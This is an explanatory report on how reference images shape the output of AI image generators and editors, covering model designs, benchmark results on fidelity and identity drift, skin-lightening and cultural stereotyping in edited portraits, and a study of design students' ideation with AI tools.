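Fine-tuning changes the model's probabilities instead of giving the model another input. The designer would photograph the cloth flat, folded and draped, train the model to link the pictures with an invented word, and then ask for a market trader wearing that cloth. This can teach the model how the pattern looks from several angles. But if every photograph showed the cloth on the same wooden table, the model might learn the table too. The designer would also have to repeat the training for each new cloth or base model.

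Few commercial products let users do any of this. Companies such as OpenAI and Google don't release their models' parameters, so their users have to supply references along with the prompt.

### Models that read pictures and text together

Current products generally accept several pictures and an instruction in one request. OpenAI and Google have not published the details of their generators, but two openly described models from 2025 show how this can work.

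In FLUX.1 Kontext, an autoencoder compresses the reference into tokens, which join the tokens of the new picture in one sequence. Attention layers can then compare any part of the new picture with any part of the reference. To keep the pictures apart, the system labels each token with three coordinates (i, h, w). The coordinate i is 0 for the new picture and counts up from 1 for references, while h and w give the token's vertical and horizontal position within its picture. The 2025 model took only one reference, though the design allows more. Batifol and colleagues further trained a text-to-image model on millions of examples, each with a reference, an instruction and the desired result.

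Qwen-Image encodes the reference image twice, according to the *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025). A vision-language model processes the image together with the instruction, which helps the system determine what the picture contains and what to do with it. An autoencoder separately supplies the visual detail.

In these models, the prompt helps determine which features of the reference carry over, whereas a single image weight can't distinguish between them. Given a picture of a bird and the instruction "The bird is now sitting in a bar and enjoying a beer", FLUX.1 Kontext kept the bird and replaced the scene. Given another picture and an instruction that began "Using this style", it kept the style and replaced the subject. It also isolated a skirt from a photograph of a complete outfit, then showed its fabric in extreme close-up, which is nearly what the poster requires.

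An earlier OpenAI model had a rough equivalent of an image weight. The forum post *GPT Image 1 Input Fidelity* describes a setting that developers could turn to "high" to reproduce a supplied picture more closely. OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide* tells developers to omit that setting, and offers a transparent overlay for marking where an edit should go. OpenAI's *GPT Image 2.5 prompting guide* advises users to state what should change and what must stay the same, and to refine one thing at a time. On Scenario, a platform that resells OpenAI's models, GPT Image 2.6 can combine up to 10 reference images, according to the platform's *GPT Image* help page.

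### What the cloth fixes in the poster

Suppose the designer gives a current tool a close-up of the cloth and writes, "A poster of a market trader wearing a garment made from this cloth. Use the picture only for the cloth." The probabilities below are invented.

| Feature | Value | p(a given the text) | p(a given the text and the cloth) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern | the one in the photograph | under 0.001 | 0.95 |
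| Colours of the cloth | blue and white | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| Garment | apron | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Trader's gender | woman | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Goods | fruit and vegetables | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Viewpoint | from the front, at eye level | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Background | warm colours | 0.60 | 0.45 |

The reference fixes the pattern and colours of the cloth. The model's defaults still determine the trader's gender, age and skin tone, the goods, the viewpoint, the lighting and the lettering. If the three features in the table (gender, goods and viewpoint) vary independently, about 48 in 100 posters will still show a woman selling fruit and vegetables, seen from the front at eye level (0.70 × 0.85 × 0.80), the same as without the reference.

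A photograph of cloth also leaves the overall style open, so it does little to steer the model away from the typical AI look. Batifol and colleagues list over-saturated colours, a dominant central subject and a heavily blurred background as parts of this look, which people tend to favour when asked simply which picture they prefer.

The reference image influences some features without determining them. In the table, the garment changes a little because people make aprons from some cloths more than others, and the background changes because the blue of the cloth spreads into it. A cloth that the model associates with a particular region might also change who is shown wearing it. The reference doesn't determine everything about the cloth either, because a close-up of the middle doesn't show the border or how the fabric hangs.

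A photograph of a woman wearing the cloth in a studio would also show her face, her pose and the lighting, and the model might copy any of these despite the instruction. Cropping the photograph to the cloth excludes them more reliably, because the model then doesn't receive them.

### What gets lost before the picture forms

The encoder can discard information that the designer needs. CLIP learned by matching web pictures with their captions, which favors preserving differences that captions mention. Captions include "striped shirt" far more often than the number of threads in each stripe. An unusual weave is also rare on the web, so CLIP may represent it much like the nearest common one. The generator would then produce the common weave, a default from the training data, even though the designer supplied a picture of a different one. Ye and colleagues note that their single CLIP summary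 may lose information from the reference, though they did not test rare patterns.

Autoencoders lose less because their developers train them to reconstruct pictures, but they still lose some detail. Batifol and colleagues compressed and restored 4,096 photographs with several autoencoders. The one in FLUX.1 scored 31.1 decibels on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 25.0 for the one in early Stable Diffusion. Every 10 decibels corresponds to a tenfold reduction in squared error, so FLUX.1's autoencoder had roughly a quarter of the squared error. Fine threads and small lettering are more likely to survive in the newer model.

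A system can lose much more of a reference image's detail if it first turns the image into a caption. A photograph of a cloth might become "blue cotton with white geometric shapes", and the generator would then use its defaults for the details the caption omits.

*MultiRef* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence of the drawback. It tested systems in which a language model processed the references and Stable Diffusion drew the result, presumably from a text prompt. The test used 1,000 real requests from a Reddit forum where people ask for help with photo editing, and a language model scored the results from 0 to 1. Claude with Stable Diffusion 3.5 had the highest image quality score of these combinations, at 0.774, but scored only 0.462 for fidelity to the references. Edits that people had made with professional software scored 0.706 for fidelity.

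In a separate set of 990 artificial tasks, the same combination did well on subject but badly on layout. Its subject score was 0.858, close to the 0.869 for the original picture each task was built from. Its score for reproducing a map of the regions in a picture was 0.147, against 0.772 for the original. ACE, a model that takes in pictures directly, scored 0.720 on subject and 0.382 on layout. The subject scores probably overstate the performance of systems that rely on text, because most of these tasks also supplied a written caption of the desired picture. The gap in layout is expected, since a short description rarely gives the position of every object.

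### How closely systems follow their references

In 2025, the leading open models were poor at combining references. The abstract of *MultiRef* names OmniGen as the best, performing 66.6% as well as the reference solutions on artificial tasks and 79.0% as well on real ones. However, the detailed results for the artificial tasks put ACE ahead on average fidelity, with 0.553 (78% of the original pictures' score of 0.709) against OmniGen's 0.464 (65%), so the best model depends on the measure. The order of the inputs could also matter. When Chen and colleagues switched it, ACE's error in following depth maps roughly doubled, from 0.037 to 0.077.

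Commercial models are now far better at this. *MDMR-Bench* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,390 tasks, such as combining people and objects from different pictures or transferring a texture, hairstyle or pose between them. The language model Gemini 3 Pro answered yes-or-no questions about each result, and the scores are percentages of favourable answers.

| Model | Follows the instruction | Preserves details of the references | Avoids unrequested changes | Overall |
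|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2 | 90.1 | 87.4 | 84.5 | 88.8 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 91.2 | 84.6 | 80.4 | 85.1 |
| Seedream 5.0 | 86.2 | 74.0 | 71.5 | 78.8 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 90.3 | 72.1 | 56.8 | 77.5 |
| FLUX.2 | 46.5 | 50.0 | 51.5 | 51.3 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 47.7 | 46.4 | 49.1 | 49.9 |

The overall score also covers composition and image quality. GPT-Image-1.5 and GPT-Image-2 followed instructions about equally well, but the older model made many more unrequested changes. A designer who checked only whether the trader wore the right cloth would miss that difference.

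These percentages don't give the share of usable pictures. If a picture had to pass ten independent checks, each with an 84.5% chance of success, 19% of pictures would pass them all. Failures tend to cluster in the same pictures, so the real share would be higher, but it is still ordinary to get a poster that needs correction.

Gemini's answers agreed with the majority of five human judges 85% of the time, so the ranking of the models is more trustworthy than a gap of a few points between two of them. About 29% of the reference images were generated with AI tools from OpenAI and Google, which could favour those companies' models.

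The type of task matters most for the open models. FLUX.2 scored 73.5 when it had to combine whole people or objects, but 47.9 when it had to transfer a single attribute, which is what the poster requires. GPT-Image-2 scored 91.5 and 90.2 on the same two types of task. Tasks with more references were also harder. On attribute transfer, the average score across ten models was about 11 points lower with four references than with two. The four-reference tasks may have differed in other ways, but it's probably still best to leave out unneeded references. The models had the most trouble with attributes of people, such as expressions, makeup and hairstyles.

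### Identity drift over repeated edits

If the trader is a real person, small errors matter more. Identity drift is an unrequested change in who or what is shown when someone edits or reuses a picture. Ren and colleagues measured it for about 300 people in September 2026. A face-recognition model turned each face into a list of numbers f, and they averaged these over a person's photographs to get an anchor,

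anchor = norm[(1/n) Σ f(rᵢ)]

where norm scales the list to a length of 1. The score is the cosine similarity between a generated face and this anchor. It equals 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, but it isn't a percentage, so 0.64 doesn't mean that 64% of someone's identity survived.

| System | New picture of the person | Edited picture |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
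| GPT-Image-2 with Phota | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Nano Banana 2 with Phota | 0.75 | 0.76 |

Phota learns a person's appearance once and supplies it to different image models. Ren and colleagues work for the company that sells it. The comparison also favours Phota, because it learned from the same set of photographs that defined the anchor. The ordinary models received one reference photograph when generating a new picture, and only the picture itself when editing. Some of the improvement may therefore come from having more photographs. In a smaller study, people who knew the subjects preferred the results with Phota, which suggests that the improvement is visible, but that study covered only ten people.

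The results for ordinary models are useful regardless of how good Phota is. GPT-Image-2's score fell from about 0.71 to 0.53 over four successive edits, and Nano Banana 2's from 0.65 to about 0.50. Each edit starts from the previous output, so an error in the person's appearance carries over into the next picture. GPT-Image-2 also did worse on small faces, scoring about 0.71 when the face was large in the picture and 0.56 when it took up less than a tenth of the height, as it would in a poster that shows the trader behind a full stall. These scores don't show how the faces changed, such as whether they became younger or lighter.

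Newer products may drift less. OpenAI says that Images 2.6, released in November 2026, keeps characters, products and brand details consistent through editing, and Ideogram says that its 4.6 model leaves the rest of a picture untouched "edit after edit". These are the companies' own claims, and Ren and colleagues' benchmark predates OpenAI's release. A designer can also reduce the risk of drift by starting each new version from the original photograph and putting all the changes into one instruction, so that errors build up over fewer rounds.

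## What a reference image does to stereotypes about people and cultures

A portrait shows the age, gender and skin tone that a written prompt usually leaves open. If the portrait overrides the model's defaults, someone who uploads a photograph of a Black woman and asks to see her as a chief executive should get the same woman in a suit. In *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether image editors preserve the person's appearance in this way.

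### One instruction, 84 portraits

The researchers took 84 portraits from FairFace, a public collection of face photographs labelled by race, gender and age, with one portrait for each combination of seven racial groups, two genders and six age bands, from the twenties to over seventy. They paired every portrait with 20 editing instructions. Ten asked for the person to be shown in a job, such as senior executive, medical specialist, housekeeper or fashion model. The other ten described circumstances, such as using a wheelchair, collecting free meals or being thirty years older. None mentioned race, skin tone or gender. Three image editors whose parameters anyone can download, FLUX.2-dev, Step1X-Edit and Qwen-Image-Edit, produced a total of 5,040 edited portraits.

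Two vision-language models, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini, compared each result with the original and rated it on five scales from 1 to 5. On the skin-tone scale, 3 means no change and higher numbers mean lighter skin. On the race and gender scales, 1 means no change, and Seo, Hong and colleagues counted scores of 3 or more as a change. The other two scales covered age and how fully the editor carried out the instruction.

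Depending on the editor, 62–71% of the edited portraits showed lighter skin than the originals. The share was 72–75% for portraits of Indian and Black people, 54% for East Asian people and 44% for White people. Changes in apparent race were rarer but more uneven.

| Person in the original | Race changed, FLUX.2-dev | Race changed, Qwen-Image-Edit | Race changed, Step1X-Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian | 18.5% | 8.8% | 14.2% |
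| Middle Eastern | 17.9% | 12.1% | 10.0% |
| Black | 16.7% | 6.7% | 15.1% |
| Latino | 15.1% | 14.2% | 11.7% |
| Southeast Asian | 15.1% | 15.8% | 3.8% |
| East Asian | 9.6% | 5.4% | 1.7% |
| White | 1.3% | 1.7% | 0.0% |

Averaged over the three editors, apparent race changed in 14% of the results for Indian portraits and 1% of those for White portraits. Each group had only 12 portraits, so one oddly lit photograph could change a group's rate for one editor by up to 8 percentage points. The order of the six non-White groups is therefore unreliable, and it differs between editors. But White portraits had the lowest rate with all three editors, and an unlucky choice of photographs could produce that result only if it affected several groups at once.

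Step1X-Edit had a lower overall rate (8.0%) than FLUX.2-dev (13.4%) and Qwen-Image-Edit (9.2%), but it also ignored or barely carried out the instruction in 21.6% of cases, compared with 6.2% for FLUX.2-dev and 3.0% for Qwen-Image-Edit. When an editor leaves the picture unchanged, the face stays the same too, so the lower rate is less reassuring than it looks.

Seo, Hong and colleagues describe the overall pattern as a drift towards lighter or more White-looking people. They scored how much each person's race seemed to change but not which group the new face resembled, so the evidence for the drift's direction comes from skin-tone scores and examples. In one example, an image-editing model turned a Black woman in her thirties into a chief executive, lightened her skin from deep brown to medium tan and changed the texture of her hair.

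### How much of the lightening people could see

Human ratings also showed skin lightening, but only about a third as much as the two models' ratings. Thirty people rated 500 of the edited portraits, with three ratings for each. On a scale where 3 means no change, their average skin-tone score was about 3.2 for every editor, while the two models' averages for the same portraits were 3.5 to 3.6.

Some of the gap probably comes from how Seo, Hong and colleagues combined the two models' scores. When the scores differed by one step, they took the average and rounded it up. A portrait scored 3 (no change) by one model and 4 (slight lightening) by the other therefore counted as lighter, while one scored 2 (slight darkening) and 3 counted as unchanged. Rounding adds half a point each time, so if the scores differed by one step on 40% of the portraits, it would raise the average by 0.2. The 62–71%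 is therefore likely to be too high.

The lightening of White portraits also suggests that the editors brighten pictures in general, perhaps because they replace ordinary lighting with something closer to studio lighting. General brightening could produce part of the difference between groups, since a very light face has little room to become a shade lighter. The instructions to the two models stated the race of the person in the original portrait, which might also have influenced the scores.

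Neither problem eliminates the group difference. The human raters also gave significantly different skin-tone scores to different racial groups, although the statistical test treats the 500 portraits as independent when they come from only 84 people. The human raters' average scores for race change (1.4 to 1.5) were close to the models' (1.4 to 1.6). Brighter lighting also wouldn't explain changes in hair texture. These results are all consistent with general brightening plus a smaller drift that mostly affects people who are not White.

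The evidence on gender is weaker than it first appears. In a separate test, Seo, Hong and colleagues gave two of the editors a photograph of a man, a photograph of a woman and a sentence about an occupation. The results matched the occupation's gender stereotype 84% of the time for FLUX.2-dev and 86% for Qwen-Image-Edit. But 40 of the 50 sentences contain a pronoun that fits the stereotype, as in "The lawyer hired the assistant because he needed help with cases." An editor that draws a man for that sentence may only be following the text. It may also have used the photograph of the man rather than turning the woman into a man.

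### Describing the person in words

Seo, Hong and colleagues also tried a remedy that needs no access to the model's parameters. They used Gemini to describe the skin tone, face shape, eyes, nose, lips, hair and distinctive features in the original portrait, then put the description before the instruction. The description used phrases such as "deep brown skin with warm undertones" and avoided naming a race, because a racial label could itself trigger a stereotype. They repeated 500 of the edits this way and reported the effect on race change for FLUX.2-dev, the editor with the most drift.

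| Person in the original | Change in race-change score |
|---|---|
| Black | −1.48 |
| Indian | −1.23 |
| Latino | −1.08 |
| Southeast Asian | −0.88 |
| Middle Eastern | −0.79 |
| East Asian | −0.56 |
| White | −0.06 |

These reductions are too large to fit the paper's other figures. The groups were almost equal in size, so the average reduction is about 0.87. But FLUX.2-dev's average score without the description was 1.62, and the lowest possible score is 1, so the average could fall by at most 0.62. The reductions reported for gender change are also too large, averaging 0.52 from a starting point only 0.41 above the minimum. One possible explanation is that the reductions cover only portraits in which the person's race had visibly changed, but Seo, Hong and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy.

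The human raters also saw less change in the person when the instruction included a description, so the remedy probably helps, though by an unknown amount. However, the score for carrying out the requested edit fell by 0.43, apparently because the editors also kept more of what the user wanted to change. Seo, Hong and colleagues point out that the remedy also gives extra work to the people whose portraits the editors already handle worst.

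### Edits to hair, hats and poses

Much of this drift may depend on the kind of instruction. In *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing*, Nair, Pandit and Kerner (2026) used instructions that suggest no occupation or social position, such as crimson hair, a hat or a turn of the head. They applied these instructions four in a row to about a thousand celebrity photographs, using six editors, and evaluated about a million pictures.

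The researchers used face-recognition software to check whether the person stayed recognisable, comparing each result with other photographs of the same celebrity. For most editors, similarity averaged over the four edits was 22–33% lower than for the original photograph. Pose edits usually reduced it the most. Only two of the six editors showed a consistent gender or skin-tone gap on this measure. Qwen-Edit preserved women's faces less well than men's in one of the two photo collections. Flux-Dev did worse with dark-skinned people, but its similarity scores fell by more than 80%, so it hardly preserved anyone's face.

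Unrequested changes were less evenly spread. Nair and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash list each person's hair, facial hair, hat, glasses and head position before and after every edit, and counted the unrequested differences. On mixed sequences of edits, Nano Banana made 39 such changes per 100 instructions for dark-skinned men and 21.5 for light-skinned men. All six editors did worst on dark-skinned men in these sequences.

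Counting errors could explain some of that gap. Gemini's lists agreed with human labels only about 80% of the time, and an error in either list can look like an unrequested change. If Gemini made more errors with dark-skinned men, those errors would have exaggerated the gap. The photographs with skin-tone labels also included just 16 dark-skinned men and 15 dark-skinned women. Because skin tone wasn't on the list, the counts don't show whether plain edits lighten people's skin. At most, the results suggest that editors can keep people of different groups about equally recognisable when the instruction doesn't evoke a type of person.

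### Countries and local detail

Several of the researchers who did the portrait audit also studied places and customs in *Exposing Blindspots* (Seo, Choi and colleagues, 2026). It covers China, India, Kenya, Korea, Nigeria and the United States, with subjects ranging from houses and staple foods to weddings and wildlife. They first tested five families of open models with text alone. Each prompt asked for a traditional version of the subject, a modern version or neither, and some prompts named no country.

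They used CLIP to turn the pictures into numbers, sorted them into clusters and compared how each country's pictures were spread across the clusters. The closest match was between the United States and prompts that named no country, with a similarity of 0.892. China and Korea came next at 0.888, followed by Kenya and Nigeria at 0.864. The US pictures and those for no country also tended to look modern in all five model families. The top two similarities are nearly equal, and the method loses a lot of detail because it reduces each picture to two numbers before sorting. Still, the result fits the pictures themselves, where adding "United States" to the prompt for a bride and groom, a chef or a farmer made almost no visible difference.

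A designer can try to correct this default by giving an editing model a picture and asking for the right country. Seo, Choi and colleagues gave the model the same instruction five times in a row, asking it to change the image to represent, for example, a traditional house in Kenya. People from each country rated the pictures for their own country on image quality and cultural representation, and the average of the two ratings fell sharply over the rounds. CLIPScore, a standard automatic measure of how well a picture matches its prompt, stayed flat or rose slightly.

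CLIPScore can miss this loss because it compares a picture with a short text as a whole, so a house that CLIP recognises as Kenyan can score well with the wrong roof. A falling average of quality and culture doesn't prove that culture declined either, because repeated editing also causes damage such as blurring and smearing. Seo, Choi and colleagues therefore built a second measure, in which one model writes yes-or-no questions from Wikipedia articles and another answers them from the picture. Its scores also fell. Given four versions of a picture, it picked the same best version as human raters 73.8% of the time and the same worst version 83.7% of the time, against 25% by chance. But any measure that fell steadily with each edit might do nearly as well if people usually prefer the unedited picture and dislike the last one most.

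Another experiment started from a green mannequin on a white background. The editors added a local background, text in the local script, food, clothing and traditional accessories, one at a time. The text was often gibberish. Image quality ratings fell as the additions accumulated and were lowest after the accessories, the final step.

Seo, Choi and colleagues then used two editors to transform whole scenes into the style of another country. The editors kept the layout and poses but often marked the country with a flag or a change of colours, and made few changes to clothing, buildings or signs. They tended to turn pictures for countries other than the United States into drawings or paintings, while pictures for the United States stayed photographic. The word "style" in the instruction, which invites a painterly result, doesn't explain this difference.

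In these scenes, people often kept their original skin tone and features when the target was an African or Asian country. Seo, Choi and colleagues count this as a failure to adapt, but the portrait audit required a person's appearance to stay the same. Neither standard is wrong, because someone retouching a portrait wants the same person back, while someone relocating an advertisement from Chicago to Lagos may want a different cast. The instruction has to specify whether the people should change, and "Transform this image into the Nigerian style" leaves that unclear.

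### Retrieving pictures of varied people

The more favourable results come from systems that find the reference images themselves. *FairRAG* (Shrestha, Zou and colleagues, 2024) supplied photographs of varied people to Stable Diffusion 2.1 as it generated pictures of 80 occupations and social roles. For a prompt such as "Photo of an engineer", the system added "with any age, gender, skin tone" and searched about 331,000 photographs for the 250 closest matches. It then chose 20 of these, favouring people from less common groups. CLIP and a small trained layer turned each chosen photograph into one extra token for the prompt, and Stable Diffusion generated one picture for each photograph.

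Shrestha and colleagues measured variety by normalised entropy, which is 1 when all groups are equally common. The last column treats each combination of age, gender and skin tone as a separate group.

| Method | Age | Gender | Skin tone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.220 | 0.273 | 0.224 | 0.188 |
| Prompts that name a group | 0.426 | 0.766 | 0.334 | 0.341 |
| Closest photographs | 0.417 | 0.582 | 0.439 | 0.374 |
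| FairRAG | 0.559 | 0.800 | 0.416 | 0.438 |
| Photographs chosen by FairRAG | 0.546 | 0.902 | 0.526 | 0.478 |

The combined score is better than it looks, because six age bands, two genders and ten skin tones make 120 combinations, and even 20 pictures that each showed a different one would score only about 0.63. FairRAG more than doubled the original model's score. Its pictures were also more like real photographs than the original model's, by a standard measure.

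Most of the gain over the original model came from using photographs at all. Taking the closest matches doubled the combined score, and FairRAG's steps to balance the selection added less. On skin tone, the closest matches alone scored slightly higher than the balanced selection.

Prompts that named a group did almost as well as FairRAG on gender, so an illustrator who only wants as many women as men may not need photographs. Photographs had a clearer advantage for age and skin tone. The written prompts used only three phrases for skin, from "light-skinned" to "dark-skinned", while the score was based on ten tones, and a photograph can show the tones in between.

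Text-based methods have continued to develop alongside retrieval. *KG-FairDiff* (2026) uses a structured collection of cultural knowledge to revise prompts, and reports fairer results for gender, race and age on eight systems, including GPT-Image-1 and Gemini 3 Pro. It reports reducing one bias score by up to 20 times as much as an earlier method, MinorityPrompt. That ratio could be large just because MinorityPrompt reduced the score very little, so it doesn't show how much bias remains.

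### Photographs of local objects

Photographs are most useful when the model doesn't know what a word refers to. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026) reports that Stable Diffusion 3, when asked for a Chundan Vallam, a racing boat whose name comes from a local Indian language, drew South Asian homes, people and food. The model seems to have recognised the region from the name and drawn things it associates with that region. Longer prompts that DALL-E had rewritten produced better pictures, but a photograph would supply the shape of the hull directly.

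In *SAVIER*, Thai, Khong and Le (2026) measured how much photographs help with this kind of object. They wrote 50 prompts that each name one Vietnamese object or custom, such as a Cham tower or a water-puppet show, without describing it. A person verified a checklist of visible details for each prompt, and a vision-language model scored the generated pictures against it. A score of 100 means every required detail is present.

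| Input | SDXL | FLUX.1-dev |
|---|---|---|
| Short prompt | 52.9 | 44.8 |
| Longer prompt with cultural descriptions | 55.6 | 59.1 |
| Longer prompt and photographs | 72.3 | 65.3 |
| Full SAVIER system | 69.6 | 67.3 |

The full system also has a language model inspect a first draft and correct the prompt. This step made no reliable difference to the checklist score, so the photographs account for most of the improvement over the longer prompt. For SDXL, the photographs added nearly 17 points and the descriptions fewer than 3. For FLUX.1-dev, the descriptions added 14 points and the photographs about 6 more, so descriptions can produce much of the improvement when a model handles long prompts well.

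Photographs made some pictures worse. With the full system, scores fell for 8 of the 50 prompts on SDXL and 10 on FLUX.1-dev. The score for the Cham tower rose from 66.7 to 100 on SDXL but fell to 33.3 on FLUX.1-dev. Thai and colleagues generated only one picture per prompt and had no human ratings of the results, so chance may have strongly affected the scores for individual objects. The averages are more reliable, but they come from two fairly old generators.

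In *ImageRAG*, Shalev-Arkushin, Gal and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern for rare animals and plants. Their system generates a draft, uses a vision-language model to identify what is missing and retrieves photographs of those things. On iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife species, GPT's scores out of 1 rose from 0.07 to 0.56 for the generator OmniGen, from 0.07 to 0.31 for FLUX and from 0.51 to 0.70 for SDXL. Gains were much smaller where the model already did well. On a collection of bird species, SDXL's score rose from 0.94 to 0.97.

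The photographs came from a sample of 350,000 LAION pictures, so a model can fail to draw something that is present in the kind of data it trains on. Shalev-Arkushin and colleagues suggest that finding a picture is easier than drawing one. SDXL uses CLIP to encode prompts, yet it sometimes fails to draw a species that CLIP finds easily.

### When the reference outweighs the default

FairRAG's success is compatible with the drift in edited portraits, because Shrestha and colleagues measured the mix of people across a whole set of images, while Seo, Hong and colleagues compared each person with the original. Suppose a model draws dark-skinned people 5% of the time, a retrieval system supplies photographs in which half the people have dark skin, and the generator noticeably lightens a quarter of those people. Dark-skinned people would still make up 37.5% of the output, up from 5%. FairRAG's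 own figures show some loss of this kind, with variety in skin tone falling from 0.526 in the photographs it chose to 0.416 in the pictures it made from them.

A reference also has to show the feature that matters, as a photograph of a Cham tower shows its brickwork and outline. When Seo, Choi and colleagues asked the editor to make a picture Nigerian, the starting picture came from another country, so it contained no information about Nigerian clothes or buildings. The editor had to fill these in from its own defaults, and a flag is about the most common thing associated with a country in captions. A photograph of a street in Lagos, as a second reference, would probably have helped more than repeating the instruction.

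Skin tone in a portrait is an in-between case because the picture shows it but the lighting affects how it looks. A dim photograph of someone with medium skin can resemble a well-lit photograph of someone with dark skin. An editor that moves the person into a bright office has to separate the skin from the light, and its defaults can influence how it does so. To apply Bayes' rule as in the earlier chair example, suppose a photograph of someone with dark skin fits dark skin three times better than medium skin, but the instruction "senior executive" makes medium skin ten times more likely than dark skin. The odds would then be 10 to 3 in favour of medium skin, and the editor would lighten the person's skin 77% of the time. With the instruction "add a hat", which favours neither skin tone, it would do so 25% of the time. A written description of the skin tone or a better-lit photograph would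 shift the odds back towards dark skin.

These numbers are invented, and nobody has shown that editors work this way. If they do, role instructions should cause more drift than plain ones, which fits the difference between the two portrait studies. But those studies also used different editors, photographs and measures. A proper test would give the same editor the same portraits with both kinds of instruction and compare the skin tones.

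### References found by search

If a designer or a program searches for the reference, the results carry a skew of their own. *A Unified Debiasing Approach for Vision-Language Models across Modalities and Tasks* (2024) gives the example of searching for "a person in a suit" hurrying across a street, which returns more men than women because the search model associates suits with men. Researchers measure this by comparing each group's share of the top results with its share of the whole collection. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) uses the top 100 results and, for each query, takes the largest value of

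|log(share in the results / share in the collection)|

If half the people in a collection are women but only 30 of the top 100 results show women, the score is |log(0.3 / 0.5)|, or 0.51. A score of 0 means the search added no skew, but the collection itself can still be skewed, since the measure uses the collection's proportions as the baseline.

Photo collections also differ in what they show of a place. *Improving Geo-diversity of Generated Images with Contextualized Vendi Score Guidance* (2024) used real photographs of household objects from GeoDE and DollarStreet to make generated objects more geographically varied. People photographed objects in their own regions for GeoDE, while photographers for DollarStreet travelled to various regions, focusing especially on disadvantaged and isolated areas. A designer who used a DollarStreet photo as the reference for "a kitchen in Nigeria" might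 replace the model's American default with a stereotype of poverty.

Image search can also return generated pictures. *Invisible Relevance Bias* (2023) reports that image-search models tended to rank AI-generated pictures above real ones, even when the generated pictures matched the query no better. A designer who uses a generated picture as a reference may bring back the defaults the reference was supposed to remove.

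Finding the right object is difficult even for current AI agents. For *Agentic Image Generation in the Wild* (2026), Li, Qin and colleagues wrote 500 prompts about things that had just appeared in the news in July 2026. Without references, Nano Banana Pro scored 26.1 out of 100 for depicting them correctly in the requested scene. With references from an agent the team had trained for the task, it scored 58.9. On the prompts about culture, its score rose from 22.4 to 58.7. These gains come from showing the model things it could not have known about, so they don't measure a reduction in stereotypes.

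Their agent found a correct reference for 67.2% of the prompts, while general search systems built on models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 found one for at most 51.5%. Typical mistakes were plausible, such as last season's football kit instead of the new one. The agent did better partly because it read about the object before looking for pictures, then checked each picture against its source. It also cropped out other objects, since generators tend to reproduce everything in a reference. A designer looking for a picture of a regional costume could do the same, and would also want to know who took the photograph and whether the people in it normally dress that way.

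## Whether reference images help designers explore more widely

A photograph of a cantilever chair can help a designer avoid the five-star base that a model draws by default. It may not lead the designer to consider more kinds of chair, because twenty pictures made from that photograph may all show cantilevers. Exploring widely means producing designs that differ in kind, which researchers usually measure by sorting each person's sketches into categories and counting the categories. The simplest test would be to give every designer the same image model, give only some of them a reference image, and compare the counts. The available experiments are close to this test but don't match it exactly, and the results of the largest seem to favour text.

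### One warrior and one horse

In *The effects of generative AI model type and visual stimuli type*, Ge and Hou (2025) asked 84 environmental design students how an exhibition abroad could suggest a vast army with just one terracotta warrior and one horse. Half the students used ChatGPT-4o, which Ge and Hou classed as a text-to-image tool, and half used Midjourney, which they classed as an image-to-image tool. In each half, 21 students received two photographs from the Terracotta Warriors Museum, and the other 21 received two abstract paintings of geometric blocks based on those photographs.

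The students had 30 minutes to put down as many ideas as they could in words and rough sketches, then 25 minutes to refine one idea by hand. Eight judges, including design lecturers, museum directors and curators, scored the work from 1 to 7. Fluency measured the number of ideas, and flexibility measured the number of categories they fell into. On each measure, the student with the most scored 7 and the student with the fewest scored 1. To measure fixation, the judges gave a higher "repetition" score the more closely a student's sketches resembled the pictures that student had made with AI.

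| Score for the first 30 minutes | ChatGPT-4o | Midjourney | Abstract paintings | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | 3.69 | 2.81 | 3.60 | 2.89 |
| Fluency | 3.92 | 2.74 | 3.61 | 3.05 |
| Flexibility | 3.85 | 2.70 | 3.62 | 2.94 |
| Practicality | 4.20 | 3.00 | 3.85 | 3.34 |
| Repetition | 3.84 | 3.00 | 3.72 | 3.10 |

All these differences are statistically significant. The gaps between the two tools in originality and repetition are large, at more than 0.8 standard deviations each. The group of students that copied more from the AI's pictures also had more ideas, more kinds of idea and more original ones.

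### Why copying and originality can rise together

The repetition score compares a sketch with the pictures on that student's screen, while the originality score compares it with whatever the judges have seen before. A student who gets six AI pictures showing six different solutions, such as a hall of mirrors or a giant shadow on a wall, and copies them all closely would score high on everything in the table, including repetition. A student who gets six near-identical rows of warriors, ignores them and sketches two ordinary layouts from memory would score low on repetition, but only because the pictures contained nothing worth copying.

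The older design studies that Sio and colleagues reviewed show the same pattern. Copying narrows a designer's search when the pictures are alike, but a designer can copy every picture in a varied set and still explore widely.

The group averages don't show whether the students who copied most were also the most original. ChatGPT-4o could have raised both scores for separate reasons, even if copying itself made each student's work a little less original. Comparing students within each group would help settle this.

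### Two products, not two kinds of input

Ge and Hou attribute the difference between the groups to the type of input, but the two products differ in much more than input type. ChatGPT-4o is a language model, so a student could ask it how to suggest an army with one statue and get a list of written answers. One student's ideas included mirrors, lighting and sound, and the sound is unlikely to have come from a picture. Midjourney also accepts written prompts, so its users weren't limited to pictures.

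Every student also saw two reference pictures before starting, which Ge and Hou acknowledge may have primed them. The experiment can't show what references add, because no group worked without them. Ge and Hou conclude that both tools made the students more creative, but the experiment can't show that either, because every group used AI.

The repetition score also doesn't count copying from the supplied pictures, so a student could take an idea from a museum photograph and still get a low score. That may be why the photographs seemed to reduce fixation. Ge and Hou recommend using an image-to-image tool with concrete pictures to avoid fixation during idea generation, but in their experiment both Midjourney and the photographs were associated with fewer and less original ideas.

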